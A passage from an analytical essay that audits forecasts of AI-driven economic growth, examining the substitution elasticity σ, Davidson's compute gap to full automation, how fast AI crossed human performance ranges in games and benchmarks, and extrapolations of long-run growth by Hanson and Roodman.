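Tadepalli reports that models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is at the top of that range. Two models of AI research use lower values. The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, uses 0.33 for coding tasks. A simplified model from METR assumes that one task cannot make up for another at all, which is equivalent to a σ of 0.

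| σ | Ceiling with 50% of tasks automated | Ceiling with 90% automated | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2x | 10x | METR's simplified model |
| 0.3 | 2.7x | 27x | Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 |
| 0.33 | 2.8x | 32x | AI Futures Model |
| 0.5 | 4x | 100x | Jones and Tonetti, January 2026 |
| 0.61 | 5.9x | 370x | *GATE*; Tadepalli |
| 0.67 | 8x | 1,000x | Full Takeoff Model |
| 0.83 | 59x | 760,000x | Top of the range in *GATE* |

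(The rows for 0.33 and 0.67 use exactly one-third and two-thirds.)

Two forecasters who agree that AI can do half of all research tasks could still disagree about whether research can go twice as fast or 59 times as fast. The gap between their estimates widens as more tasks are automated, because σ is in the exponent.

### Tracing 0.61 to its source

The value 0.61 comes from work by Michael Knoblach and co-authors, who pooled published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy. *GATE* applied it to tasks in the world economy, and Tadepalli took it from *GATE* and applied it to tasks within AI research. Each new use of the value needs a separate claim that the new setting is similar to the previous one.

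| Source | Target | Similarity claim | Grade for similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour in the US economy | Tasks in the same economy | One task replaces another about as easily as machines replace workers | 2 |
| Tasks in the past US economy | Tasks in a future world economy with AI (*GATE*) | Work done by AI will depend on human work as much as work done by earlier machines did | 1 |
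| Tasks in a whole economy | Tasks within AI research (Tadepalli) | Writing code and choosing experiments depend on each other as much as farming and transport do | 1 |

Economists can partly check the first claim. Jones and Tonetti show that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour equals the elasticity between tasks, σ, if the set of automated tasks never changes. But when wages rise, firms also buy machines for tasks that people used to do. This raises the measured elasticity between capital and labour above σ, so an estimate of it is an upper bound on σ. A modeller who accepts this argument should use a value of σ below 0.61.

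The *GATE* paper acknowledges a problem with the second claim. Its model has a fixed list of tasks and a single σ, so it can't represent the complicated ways real tasks could complement and replace each other, or the new tasks that could appear as automation proceeds.

For the third claim, Tadepalli allows any σ from 0 to 0.83, partly because Whitfill and Wu's estimates for research compute and research labour differ so much. But one of those estimates, 2.58, is above that range. The lower limit of 0 is the strictest possible, and the upper limit comes from *GATE*, so it rests on the same analogy as the central value.

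Computers are a closer comparison to AI. Jones and Tonetti point out that the share of US business income paid to owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. Their equation predicts a falling share when σ is below 1.

The size of the fall is harder to reconcile with a σ of 0.3. In the same equation, a task's share of income changes in proportion to its relative output raised to the power (σ−1)/σ. If computing had grown a hundredfold relative to the rest of the economy, and computers had kept to the same tasks, a σ of 0.3 would have cut their share to about 1/46,000 of its old level. Their share fell by less than a third, which would fit a σ of about 0.93. The fall was probably this small because computers took over many new tasks, which raised their share again. The income data therefore support a σ below 1, but distinguishing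 0.3 from 0.9 would require measuring how many tasks computers took over.

### Other borrowed numbers in GATE's task model

*GATE* also uses past automation to set its starting point, where machines can already do 10% of tasks. This figure is based partly on a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found a net change of about 10% in the task content of US production between 1987 and 2017. It is also based on the rise in computing spending from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s. Epoch AI converts the 0.1% into 10% of tasks with the model's own production function, so this second piece of evidence depends on σ and is not an independent check on the model.

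The conversion also depends on how much compute it takes to replace a worker. For the easiest tasks, *GATE* uses the compute needed to run a program that recognises printed characters, about 1e15 FLOP a year. For the hardest, it starts from Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain, which comes to 3e22 FLOP a year, and increases it to 1e24. An auditor who changes the brain estimate in *GATE* therefore has to change it here as well as in the training requirement.

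With these inputs, *GATE* predicts very fast growth long before AI can do every task. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the modellers say they were surprised by how quickly explosive growth appears and how small a share of tasks AI has to automate to cause it. The ceiling formula helps explain this. Raising the automated share of tasks from 10% to 30% multiplies the ceiling on what labour can contribute by 1.9 when σ is 0.61, compared with 1.4 when σ is 0.3.

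### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

Jones and Tonetti use the task equation to work out how much of past growth came from automation. They divide the growth of productivity (output for a given amount of capital and labour) into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline includes improvement in how well people do their tasks and everything else unrelated to machines. Nobody can observe it directly, so Jones and Tonetti calculate an upper limit. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year, while the share of tasks that only people did shrank by 1.7% a year. Moving workers onto fewer tasks raises their output by the automation rate divided by 1−σ, as in the ceiling formula. With σ at 0.3, that is 2.4% a year,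 which leaves a baseline of at most about −0.1% a year.

Productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so machines must account for all of it. Capital received 35% of income, and 1.3% divided by 0.35 is about 3.7%. Using unrounded figures, Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved 3.6% a year faster than people. They also estimate that at least 87% of the productivity growth would have been lost if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950.

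The calculation assumes that businesses first automate tasks that use at least an average amount of labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption by citing Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines.

National accounts supply most of the data, but no statistical agency records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, rather than research assistants, to search the literature and list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that already existed decades ago. For each task and decade, a language model then judged whether machines did the task, or what fraction of it. Averaging the answers for private business gives an automated share of 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

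The results depend heavily on these answers. If the true automation rate is half of what ChatGPT reported, the lower limit on machines' advantage over people falls from 3.6% a year to 0.1%, and for the software industry from 3.8% to −1.0%. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The published prompt about car manufacturing also appears to contain an error, since it refers to the fraction of farms that had automated each task. On the scale used earlier, the national accounts deserve a 4 for source data, but the automation rate deserves no more than a 1 until someone checks a sample of the answers against industry records.

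### Private business or the computer industry

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. Their two calibrations, to US private business and to the computer industry, differ mainly in how fast machines improve.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
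| Period of the data | 1950–2023 | 1987–2017 |
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6% a year | 9.5% a year |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Strength of the feedback, Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long-run result | Growth approaches 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |

The long-run results are for the baseline case, in which the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth in both columns eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. They chose that rate by "introspection", guided by the low baseline in the historical data.

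Φ measures how strongly the loop feeds itself. Above 1, growth explodes even with a constant population. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for it:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate/(1−σ)) / 3%

The 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. We can use this formula to compare the effect of σ with the effect of choosing an industry. With private business's automation rate of 1.7%, Φ is 0.9 if σ is 0.2, 1.3 if σ is 0.5 and 1.6 if σ is 0.61. It passes 1 when σ is about 0.32, very close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose, so a small change in σ can decide whether growth explodes. With the computer industry's rate of about 4%, Φ is 1.5 even if σ is 0, so growth explodes whatever the value of σ.

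Choosing between the two columns therefore means choosing an analogy. One is that AI will improve and spread through the economy as tractors, machine tools and office software did. The other is that robots, vehicles and every other machine will improve as fast as computers. Data on US industry can't show which is right, because both columns describe it accurately. Jones and Tonetti treat the two columns as extremes and expect a mixture, but they don't say how much weight to give each.

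Comparing the March version of the paper with an earlier account of the work shows how much the second analogy affects the forecast. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* summarises a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026. In the fastest of the three scenarios he lists, income becomes infinite in about two centuries. In the March version, which uses the computer industry as a source, this happens within 40 years.

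The value of σ also changed. The January version used 0.5 and cited a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues as an example of surveys that find median estimates around 0.5. The March version used 0.3 and cited the same meta-analysis for a mean of 0.3. Bayesian Investor, a blog that criticised the paper in July, reports a later version with 0.2. Forecasts for the next few decades changed little. In the private business case, income in 2060 is 19% above its earlier trend in the January version and 13% above it in the March version. The modellers refit the rest of the model to the same history each time, and a lower σ reduces the estimated advantage of machines. Changing σ without refitting the model would exaggerate its effect on near-term growth.

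### Small gains from unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI did certain tasks without limit today. They use the version of the ceiling in which workers stay where they are, with a share of income, s, in place of a share of tasks:

gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

In the May 2026 slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones puts software at about 2% of US output and says that unlimited output of a task raises GDP by that task's share. This rule holds only when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. With σ at 0.3, unlimited software would raise output by only 0.9%.

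For all cognitive work, which the paper puts at a third of output, the formula gives a gain of about 19% with σ at 0.3 (the paper has 18%). With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple. The gain also depends on what displaced workers do. In this example, half of all labour income goes to cognitive work. If those workers moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain with σ at 0.3 would be 48%. Many displaced programmers would be poor electricians at first, so the gain in the first few years might be closer to 19%.

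### Whether old bottlenecks apply to AI

Critics object that past data come from machines that could do only a narrow set of tasks. A combine harvester turned the farmer's other jobs into bottlenecks because it could not learn to do them. An AI that can learn most jobs would not leave the same bottlenecks, so the history of harvesters and spreadsheets would be a poor basis for predicting its effects.

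In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey argues that the basic parts of Jones and Tonetti's model contain nothing specific to AI and would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years earlier. Research in the model improves machines across all tasks at once, whereas real companies would have a strong incentive to work on the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", a stock of AI labour that grows with investment and can do the same tasks as people. This would ease the main constraint on growth, which is how slowly human labour increases. AI might also change the research equation by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

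None of these proposals requires a different σ. Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is consistent with the ceiling formula, which gives no ceiling when x reaches 100%. Until then, the outcome depends on how fast x rises, because the ceiling grows at the automation rate divided by 1−σ. At the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year and a σ of 0.3, the ceiling grows by 2.4% a year. Bayesian Investor expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. For the ceiling to rise that fast with the same σ, the tasks left to people would have to shrink by 21% a year, about 12 times the historical rate.

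Software research may already be changing much faster than private business. Tadepalli's central inputs imply that better software alone shrinks the share of AI research tasks only people can do at a continuous rate of about 1.2 a year, some 70 times the rate for private business. But those inputs come from tests on software and research tasks. Bayesian Investor extends the trend to physical work by expecting general-purpose robots around the end of the decade. This adds another analogy, from language models to robots.

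The value of σ may also change. Economists estimate it from modest changes in wages and machine prices, but the models apply it to unlimited machine output. *AI and Scale* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, derives the elasticity between human labour and AI from the costs of training and running computer vision systems. In its projection, this elasticity starts above 1 and falls below 1 as automation spreads. The elasticity is between labour and AI rather than between pairs of tasks, so it can't be used directly in the ceiling formula, but the projected fall is a reason to doubt any single value of σ.

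The same doubt applies to optimists who rely on a high elasticity. Barnett (2025) argued that if remote work easily replaces other work, AI that does remote work could raise output enormously. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that an elasticity measured across today's whole economy cannot show whether a bottleneck exists, because some tasks may have no substitute even when the overall elasticity is high.

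Jones accepts that AI could eventually make growth explode. In the working paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he replies to the optimists that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. For example, computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In his slides, he adds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the robot car race that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2005. He also mentions Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, whose numbers and pay have since risen.

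These examples show that automating most of a job can take much longer than automating its most visible part. They are also analogies, because the driving software of 2005 and the image classifiers of 2016 could not learn other tasks. The reply is more convincing for physical and personal services than for AI research, where AI systems are already taking on many kinds of task at once.

A 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors is compatible with both positions. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises it as showing that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two sides then disagree mainly about when machines will be able to do particular jobs. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes for at least several decades. Bayesian Investor expects that by about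 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of those jobs economic growth requires.

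## The distance from partial to full automation

The argument over bottlenecks depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. The Full Takeoff Model calculates this from a distance and a speed. The distance is the effective FLOP gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them, and the speed is how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude. With human investment alone, effective compute grows by an average of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap takes about 8 years.

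The compute requirement determines when AI will be able to do every task, but a model in which AI speeds up its own development also requires an estimate of how much AI can do before then. In the best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e32 effective FLOP and all of them at 1e36.

The model weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task only if companies could profitably fit it into their work within a year. Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low because a single success such as self-driving cars might reach it, and 50% was too high because AI might already be transforming the economy at that level.

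### Evidence from AI systems

Existing AI sets an upper limit on the gap. The largest training run in 2022 used about 3e24 FLOP, which is 11.5 OOMs below 1e36. Davidson judged that even 1e27 FLOP would not be enough for 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to 9 OOMs. (His summary gives the distance from 3e24 to 1e36 as 7.5 OOMs, which is a slip. The distance is 7.5 from 3e28, a starting point that the *Takeoff speeds report* derives from the growth of AI's economic value.)

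One estimate of the gap comes from comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 100 times as much compute to train and had somewhat better algorithms, so the difference in effective compute was about 2.5 OOMs. After using both models, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size, or 5 OOMs, would take AI from 20% of language tasks to all of them. The size of each improvement is roughly a measurement, but the number of improvements needed is Davidson's impression. The *Takeoff speeds report* lowers the total to 4 OOMs because developers had since learned to divide compute better between model size and training data.

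The board game Go gives a smaller figure. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 points below the world's best player on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to DeepMind's Go program, so four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs, cover that gap. Davidson put more weight on this than on the comparison of GPT models because it is more closely tied to human abilities. But he thought the Go figure underestimates the gap for the whole economy, since Go is only one game.

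Differences between tasks widen the gap. When one forecaster extended the trends in language benchmarks, the easiest benchmark reached 90% about 4 to 5 OOMs of compute before the hardest. Davidson reduced this to 3 OOMs to account for better training methods, then added 2 because jobs vary more than benchmarks do. Benchmark designers choose questions of suitable difficulty for existing AI. AlphaStar and the first GPT model were similar in size, with 139 million and 117 million parameters, but AlphaStar took about 20,000 times as much compute to train. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's, the gap could be several OOMs wider.

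Horizon length could have a similar effect. If AI can learn 20% of tasks from ten-second samples but needs month-long samples for the rest, Cotra's formula gives a gap of just over 5 orders of magnitude. Davidson gave this little weight because he doubted how useful the concept is.

The gap may be smaller because AI may have to do most of a job's tasks before it saves much time. An AI that can write a presentation may save little time if a person first has to prepare a plan in exactly the right format. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, the economy has 100 basic tasks and each job uses 90 of them. Companies can't partly automate a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI learns the tasks in random order, it has little effect on any job until it can do nearly 90 of the 100. Almost all jobs then become automatable within a short time.

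### Evidence from brains

The main biological estimate starts from studies of brain size and IQ in people. The *Takeoff speeds report* gets from those studies to a number of FLOP as follows:

1. A brain that is 10% larger adds about 4.5 IQ points. (Davidson's summary rounds this to 5.)
2. Computing speed rises in proportion to brain size, and a larger AI model gains as much from extra computing speed as a person does.
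3. A tenfold increase equals about 24 successive increases of 10%, so it adds about 110 points, or 120 with the rounded figure.
4. Going from an IQ of 45 to one of 155 is enough to go from under 20% of tasks to nearly all of them.
5. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes 100 times as much compute. The gap is 2 OOMs.

People with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from. If AI training compute grows only as fast as the computation in a human childhood, the gap is 1 order of magnitude. Measuring the gap from an IQ of 70 to an IQ of 125 halves it again, to 0.5 orders of magnitude.

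Only the first step uses data, and those data cover only the normal range of human brain sizes. The rule works badly outside that range. Chimpanzees have about a third as many neurons as people, so the rule gives them an IQ of about 48. Rats have about a hundredth as many synapses, which gives them an IQ of about −117. Negative scores are meaningless because IQ measures a person's rank among other people. About one person in 8,000 scores above 155, and about one in 8,000 scores below 45. The scale doesn't measure the difference in ability between those ranks, or how many jobs lie between them.

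Davidson points out a different weakness in the fourth step. Human abilities tend to rise and fall together, but AI can be far ahead in one task and far behind in another. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally. AI could therefore do 20% of tasks long before it resembled a person of low intelligence, which widens the gap between partial and full automation. To allow for this, Davidson raised the estimate from about 1 OOM to between 2 and 3.

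The gap estimated by comparing species depends on which animal is assumed to be able to do 20% of tasks. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and another factor of three for better "software" makes the difference about tenfold, so choosing chimpanzees gives a gap of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If rats bred for the purpose could do 20% of tasks, which the *Takeoff speeds report* calls "not crazy", the gap is 4 to 6 OOMs. Davidson found chimpanzees the more plausible choice and settled on 3 OOMs. No experiment shows what share of paid work either animal could do.

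### How the evidence became 4 OOMs

| Evidence | Gap in OOMs | Weight | From biology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 | Partly |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Lowers that limit | 3 | No |
| Differences between tasks | About 5; 3 to 8 plausible | 4 | No |
| Progress within one task | About 5 | 3 | No |
| Horizon length | Over 5 | 2 | Partly |
| Brain size across species | About 3 | 2 | Yes |
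| Brain size across people | 2 to 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller | 4 | No |

Davidson judged from the list, without calculating an average, that the gap was about 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 possible. With horizon length at 5 and the human comparison at 2.5, the weighted average of the five lines that suggest a size is 4.2.

Removing the two brain comparisons raises the average to 5 OOMs. The increase is smaller if the average also includes a number for the difficulty of partial automation. If that number is 2 OOMs, for example, the average rises from 3.7 to 4.1. Removing the brain evidence therefore widens the gap by 0.4 to 0.8 OOM. In the simplified model used earlier for chip spending, widening the gap by a full OOM lengthens the time to cross it from 7.5 to 9.6 years.

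The biological evidence has more effect on the range. Davidson thought gaps much above 5 orders of magnitude were hard to reconcile with the relation between brain size and IQ, and gaps below 2 were hard to reconcile with how AI improves with compute. Someone who rejects the brain comparisons has less reason to doubt a gap of 6 or 7. The difficulty of partial automation is then the main argument for a gap below 3.

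Biology also affects the estimate through the compute requirement, which has the highest weight in the table, so deleting the brain comparisons but keeping the requirement of 1e36 FLOP removes only part of the analogy. If full automation takes only 1e30 FLOP, existing AI is already close to it, and Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to 2 to 3 OOMs. At 1e38 FLOP or more, his best guess rises to 5 or 6. In the Monte Carlo simulation, he redraws any combination of inputs that implies AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 OOMs.

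### Slower takeoff, earlier arrival

A wider gap makes the transition slower. Davidson calculates that human investment alone would take two to three years to cross a gap of two orders of magnitude, and about eight years to cross four. Short gaps take so little time because developers can cover the first order of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's existing chips for one training run.

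But if the final requirement stays fixed, a wider gap also brings full automation forward. With the requirement at 1e36, AI can do 20% of tasks at 1e32 if the gap is 4 OOMs, and at 1e30 if the gap is 6. If effective compute grows by 0.56 OOMs a year, it passes 1e30 about 3.6 years before 1e32, so AI starts speeding up research that much sooner.

Davidson compares the model's dates with Cotra's method for three scenarios:

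| Compute requirement | Gap in OOMs | Cotra's method | Full Takeoff Model | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 |
| 1e36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 |
| 1e39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 12 |

(The original gives 8 in the last row, which doesn't match its own dates.) The requirement rises along with the gap, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of either. Still, it fits Davidson's conclusion that full automation would probably come after 2060 only if the requirement is high and the gap is narrow. Replacing the 4 with a 5 would therefore make the takeoff longer but end sooner, and an auditor who reports only one of these effects would mislead readers about how the brain evidence affects the forecast.

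### How long AI took to pass human players

The history of AI in games offers another way to judge how far apart weak and strong human performance are. Many people once expected AI to pass through the human range very quickly, because they thought the least and most able people differ much less from each other than people do from other animals. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander writes that he found this convincing until he saw data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies evidence about the future of AI.

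AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the start of the range to 1957, when a program played at about 800 Elo, a beginner's level. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the best program's rating did not pass the best human rating until 2006. The early part of this record is weak because the 1957 rating comes from a graph whose maker gave no source. AI Impacts' companion studies include *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). An overview from AI Impacts (2020) adds StarCraft, a video game, and ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs.

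| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Better than any person, 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Better than any person, 1994 | 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Better than any person, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

These figures are durations, but a takeoff model takes a distance as input, measured here in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute. Go programs took over 30 years to cross the human range, but on Davidson's figures that range covers only 1 to 3 OOMs, which would take two to six years at 0.5 OOMs a year. Researchers spent much of the 30 years on methods that were later abandoned, using computers that were far less powerful than modern ones. A forecaster who uses the 30 years in a model of AI in general therefore also assumes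 that computing budgets will grow as slowly as they did for Go.

Games are easier for AI than most work. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from each result. A manager who reorganises a company may wait years to find out whether it worked, and can't try again from the same position. A game is also a single skill. On each task in the economy, AI could go from matching a beginner to passing the best human within 2 OOMs, but still need 8 OOMs to cover all the tasks if they came within reach at different times.

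The choice of beginner also matters. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess is a poor match for a person already doing a job. Davidson notes that the range in Go covers less than half as many Elo points if it starts just below the level at which players earn money.

AI has crossed the human range much faster on recent tests. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds that where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below them to their level or above in one to two years. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%, but models had passed the experts within roughly a year. Test writers usually aim just beyond what existing AI can do, however, so the measured period begins when AI is already partway through the human range. These results should replace chess as evidence about the pace of progress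 in language models, though they don't measure the distance from a beginner to an expert.

### Human differences as a unit of ability

The AI Futures Model uses the human range differently, to measure abilities beyond it. The model tracks "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. It defines a superhuman AI researcher as one whose taste matches that of the best human. A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the best human researcher at an AI company by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher there. The model defines general superintelligence by the same rule, applied to nearly all cognitive tasks, with the median professional in place of the median researcher.

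The model applies a measurement of people to AI that no person resembles. It assumes that the best human researcher is three standard deviations above the median and gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment. The superintelligent AI researcher leads the best human by twice that gap, which puts it nine standard deviations above the median. If every three standard deviations multiply the value of an experiment by 3.7, the AI gets 3.7³, or about 51, times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. The model also caps research taste, which lowers the figure somewhat.

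Cubing the ratio magnifies small errors in it. If the best researcher is twice as good as the median, the superintelligent one is 8 times as good, but if the best is ten times as good, the figure is 1,000. The modellers have a survey of 12 people on whether taste rises by a constant factor within the human range, which they regard as very weak evidence. No survey of people could show whether the pattern continues to nine standard deviations.

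The ratio is also hard to measure in people, and differences in pay may exaggerate it. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that annual pay runs from about $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers to more than $30 million for a few stars, a factor of 600, but it calls vast differences in ability the "naive explanation" for this gap. A company that spends billions on compute gains a great deal from a slightly better choice of experiments, so a small difference in taste could produce a large difference in pay. Nobody proposes a superintelligent researcher over 200 million times as good as a postdoc, which is what cubing 600 would imply.

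The choice of people also matters. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a "human level" based on the whole population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so it is easier for AI to reach than one based on healthy, educated adults. The paper uses human data only to fix a scale, which is sound, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. A Celsius thermometer can measure a furnace's temperature, but it can't predict how much fuel the next 100 degrees will take. Similarly, the AI Futures Model can define superintelligence in human units without a problem, but it relies on an analogy when it assumes how much each unit contributes to research.

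Direct comparisons of AI with researchers could replace part of this. *TasteVal* (2026) recruited 24 people with experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same compute, time limit and AI model to write the code, so that results would differ mainly because of the choice of experiments. The test compares AI with the best expert attempt at each task and with a deliberately weak submission that shows no taste. It can therefore show when AI reaches expert level, but with only a few experts per task, it provides little information about the gap between the median expert and the best.

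### How unevenly automation has spread

Records of AI at work now give some evidence about the gap that does not depend on brains or games. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how far coding agents have taken over the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

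| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that takes a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that takes a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. Results differed even more by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing code to run and serve models.

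Between March and October, agents' odds of success rose about threefold in both monitoring and serving code, and their odds in monitoring are now 11 times those in serving code. By a rough calculation, agents improving at the same pace would need another 13 to 16 months to do as well at serving code as they now do at monitoring. That is a little over 1 OOM of effective compute, if it keeps growing about tenfold a year as it has since 2020. The estimate is fragile because, as OpenAI warns, researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. It also covers only two kinds of work inside one company, so the gap for the whole economy should be larger.

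It is also becoming possible to check where the gap starts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes GDPval, an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In 2025, professionals rated the best model's work as good as or better than an expert's on just under half of the tasks. Extrapolating from the growth rate since 2020 puts effective compute at about 6e28 FLOP at that time. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can't do even 20% of tasks until effective compute reaches 1e32 FLOP.

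GDPval doesn't settle the matter, because its tasks come with clear instructions, and a good report doesn't prove that a company could fit the AI into its work within a year. Epoch AI has listed the tasks in AI research to track the share that AI automates, and argues that estimates of the compute needed to match top researchers have so far rested on "vibes". Tracking tasks the same way across the wider economy could date the 20% mark properly. If AI had already reached that mark at 6e28, either the gap is about 7 OOMs or full automation takes much less compute than 1e36.

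## Past economic growth as a guide to growth with AI

Forecasters who assume that AI will be able to do every cognitive task still have to estimate how fast the economy will then grow. Many start from past growth, but their estimates depend on the period they choose. Growth in world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years, which suggests that it could soon become explosive. But US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, suggesting that even great inventions don't change the growth rate.

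### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided two million years of history into periods of steady exponential growth. In the version from May 2000, they are:

| Growth mode | World output doubles every | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

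(Industry's date is late because the equation lets a new mode take over gradually. Around 2000, output was doubling about every 15 years.)

Farming economies grew 246 times as fast as hunting economies, and industrial economies grew 144 times as fast as farming ones. Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would bring a similar speed-up. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The forecast thus borrows its speed-up ratio from earlier transitions. Human history has only two examples, and Hanson took a third from the growth of animal brains.

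The result also depends on how the modes combine. When Hanson simply added four exponential curves, they fitted almost as well as the version he preferred, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but the next doubling time could be anything from 0.05 to 4 years. He also fitted both versions to data ending in 1900. The simple sum, which gave the vaguer forecast of the next doubling time, predicted 35-fold growth over the following century, closer to the actual 37-fold than the preferred version's 22-fold. In the abstract of a later revision, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

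### Roodman's curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a single continuous curve:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ

Y is world output, s is a constant, and δ allows for depreciation. Roodman also added random shocks, so that an epidemic, for example, can delay later growth. B is the number that matters most. If B is 0, growth is steady. If B is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output eventually becomes infinite. Leaving out δ and the shocks, the time until that happens is

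years left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Roodman's preferred estimate of B, based on data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, is 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about 3.5 times as fast. In his model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could either grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

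Even by the model's own formula, 2047 is probably too early. With B at 0.55, output would have to have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019 to become infinite 28 years later. Roodman notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate moves the date to the late 2060s. The fitted curve is too high because growth since 1960 has not accelerated as predicted.

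The choice of data moves the date much further, as other fits by Roodman and by AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* show:

| Data | Output or population becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output from 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population from 10,000 BCE | 2175 |
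| World economy, 0–500 CE | Between 1700 and 2000 |
| World economy, 500–1000 CE | About 2100 |
| World economy, 1300–1950 | Late 20th century |

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population figures and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing for decades.

### The steady 2%

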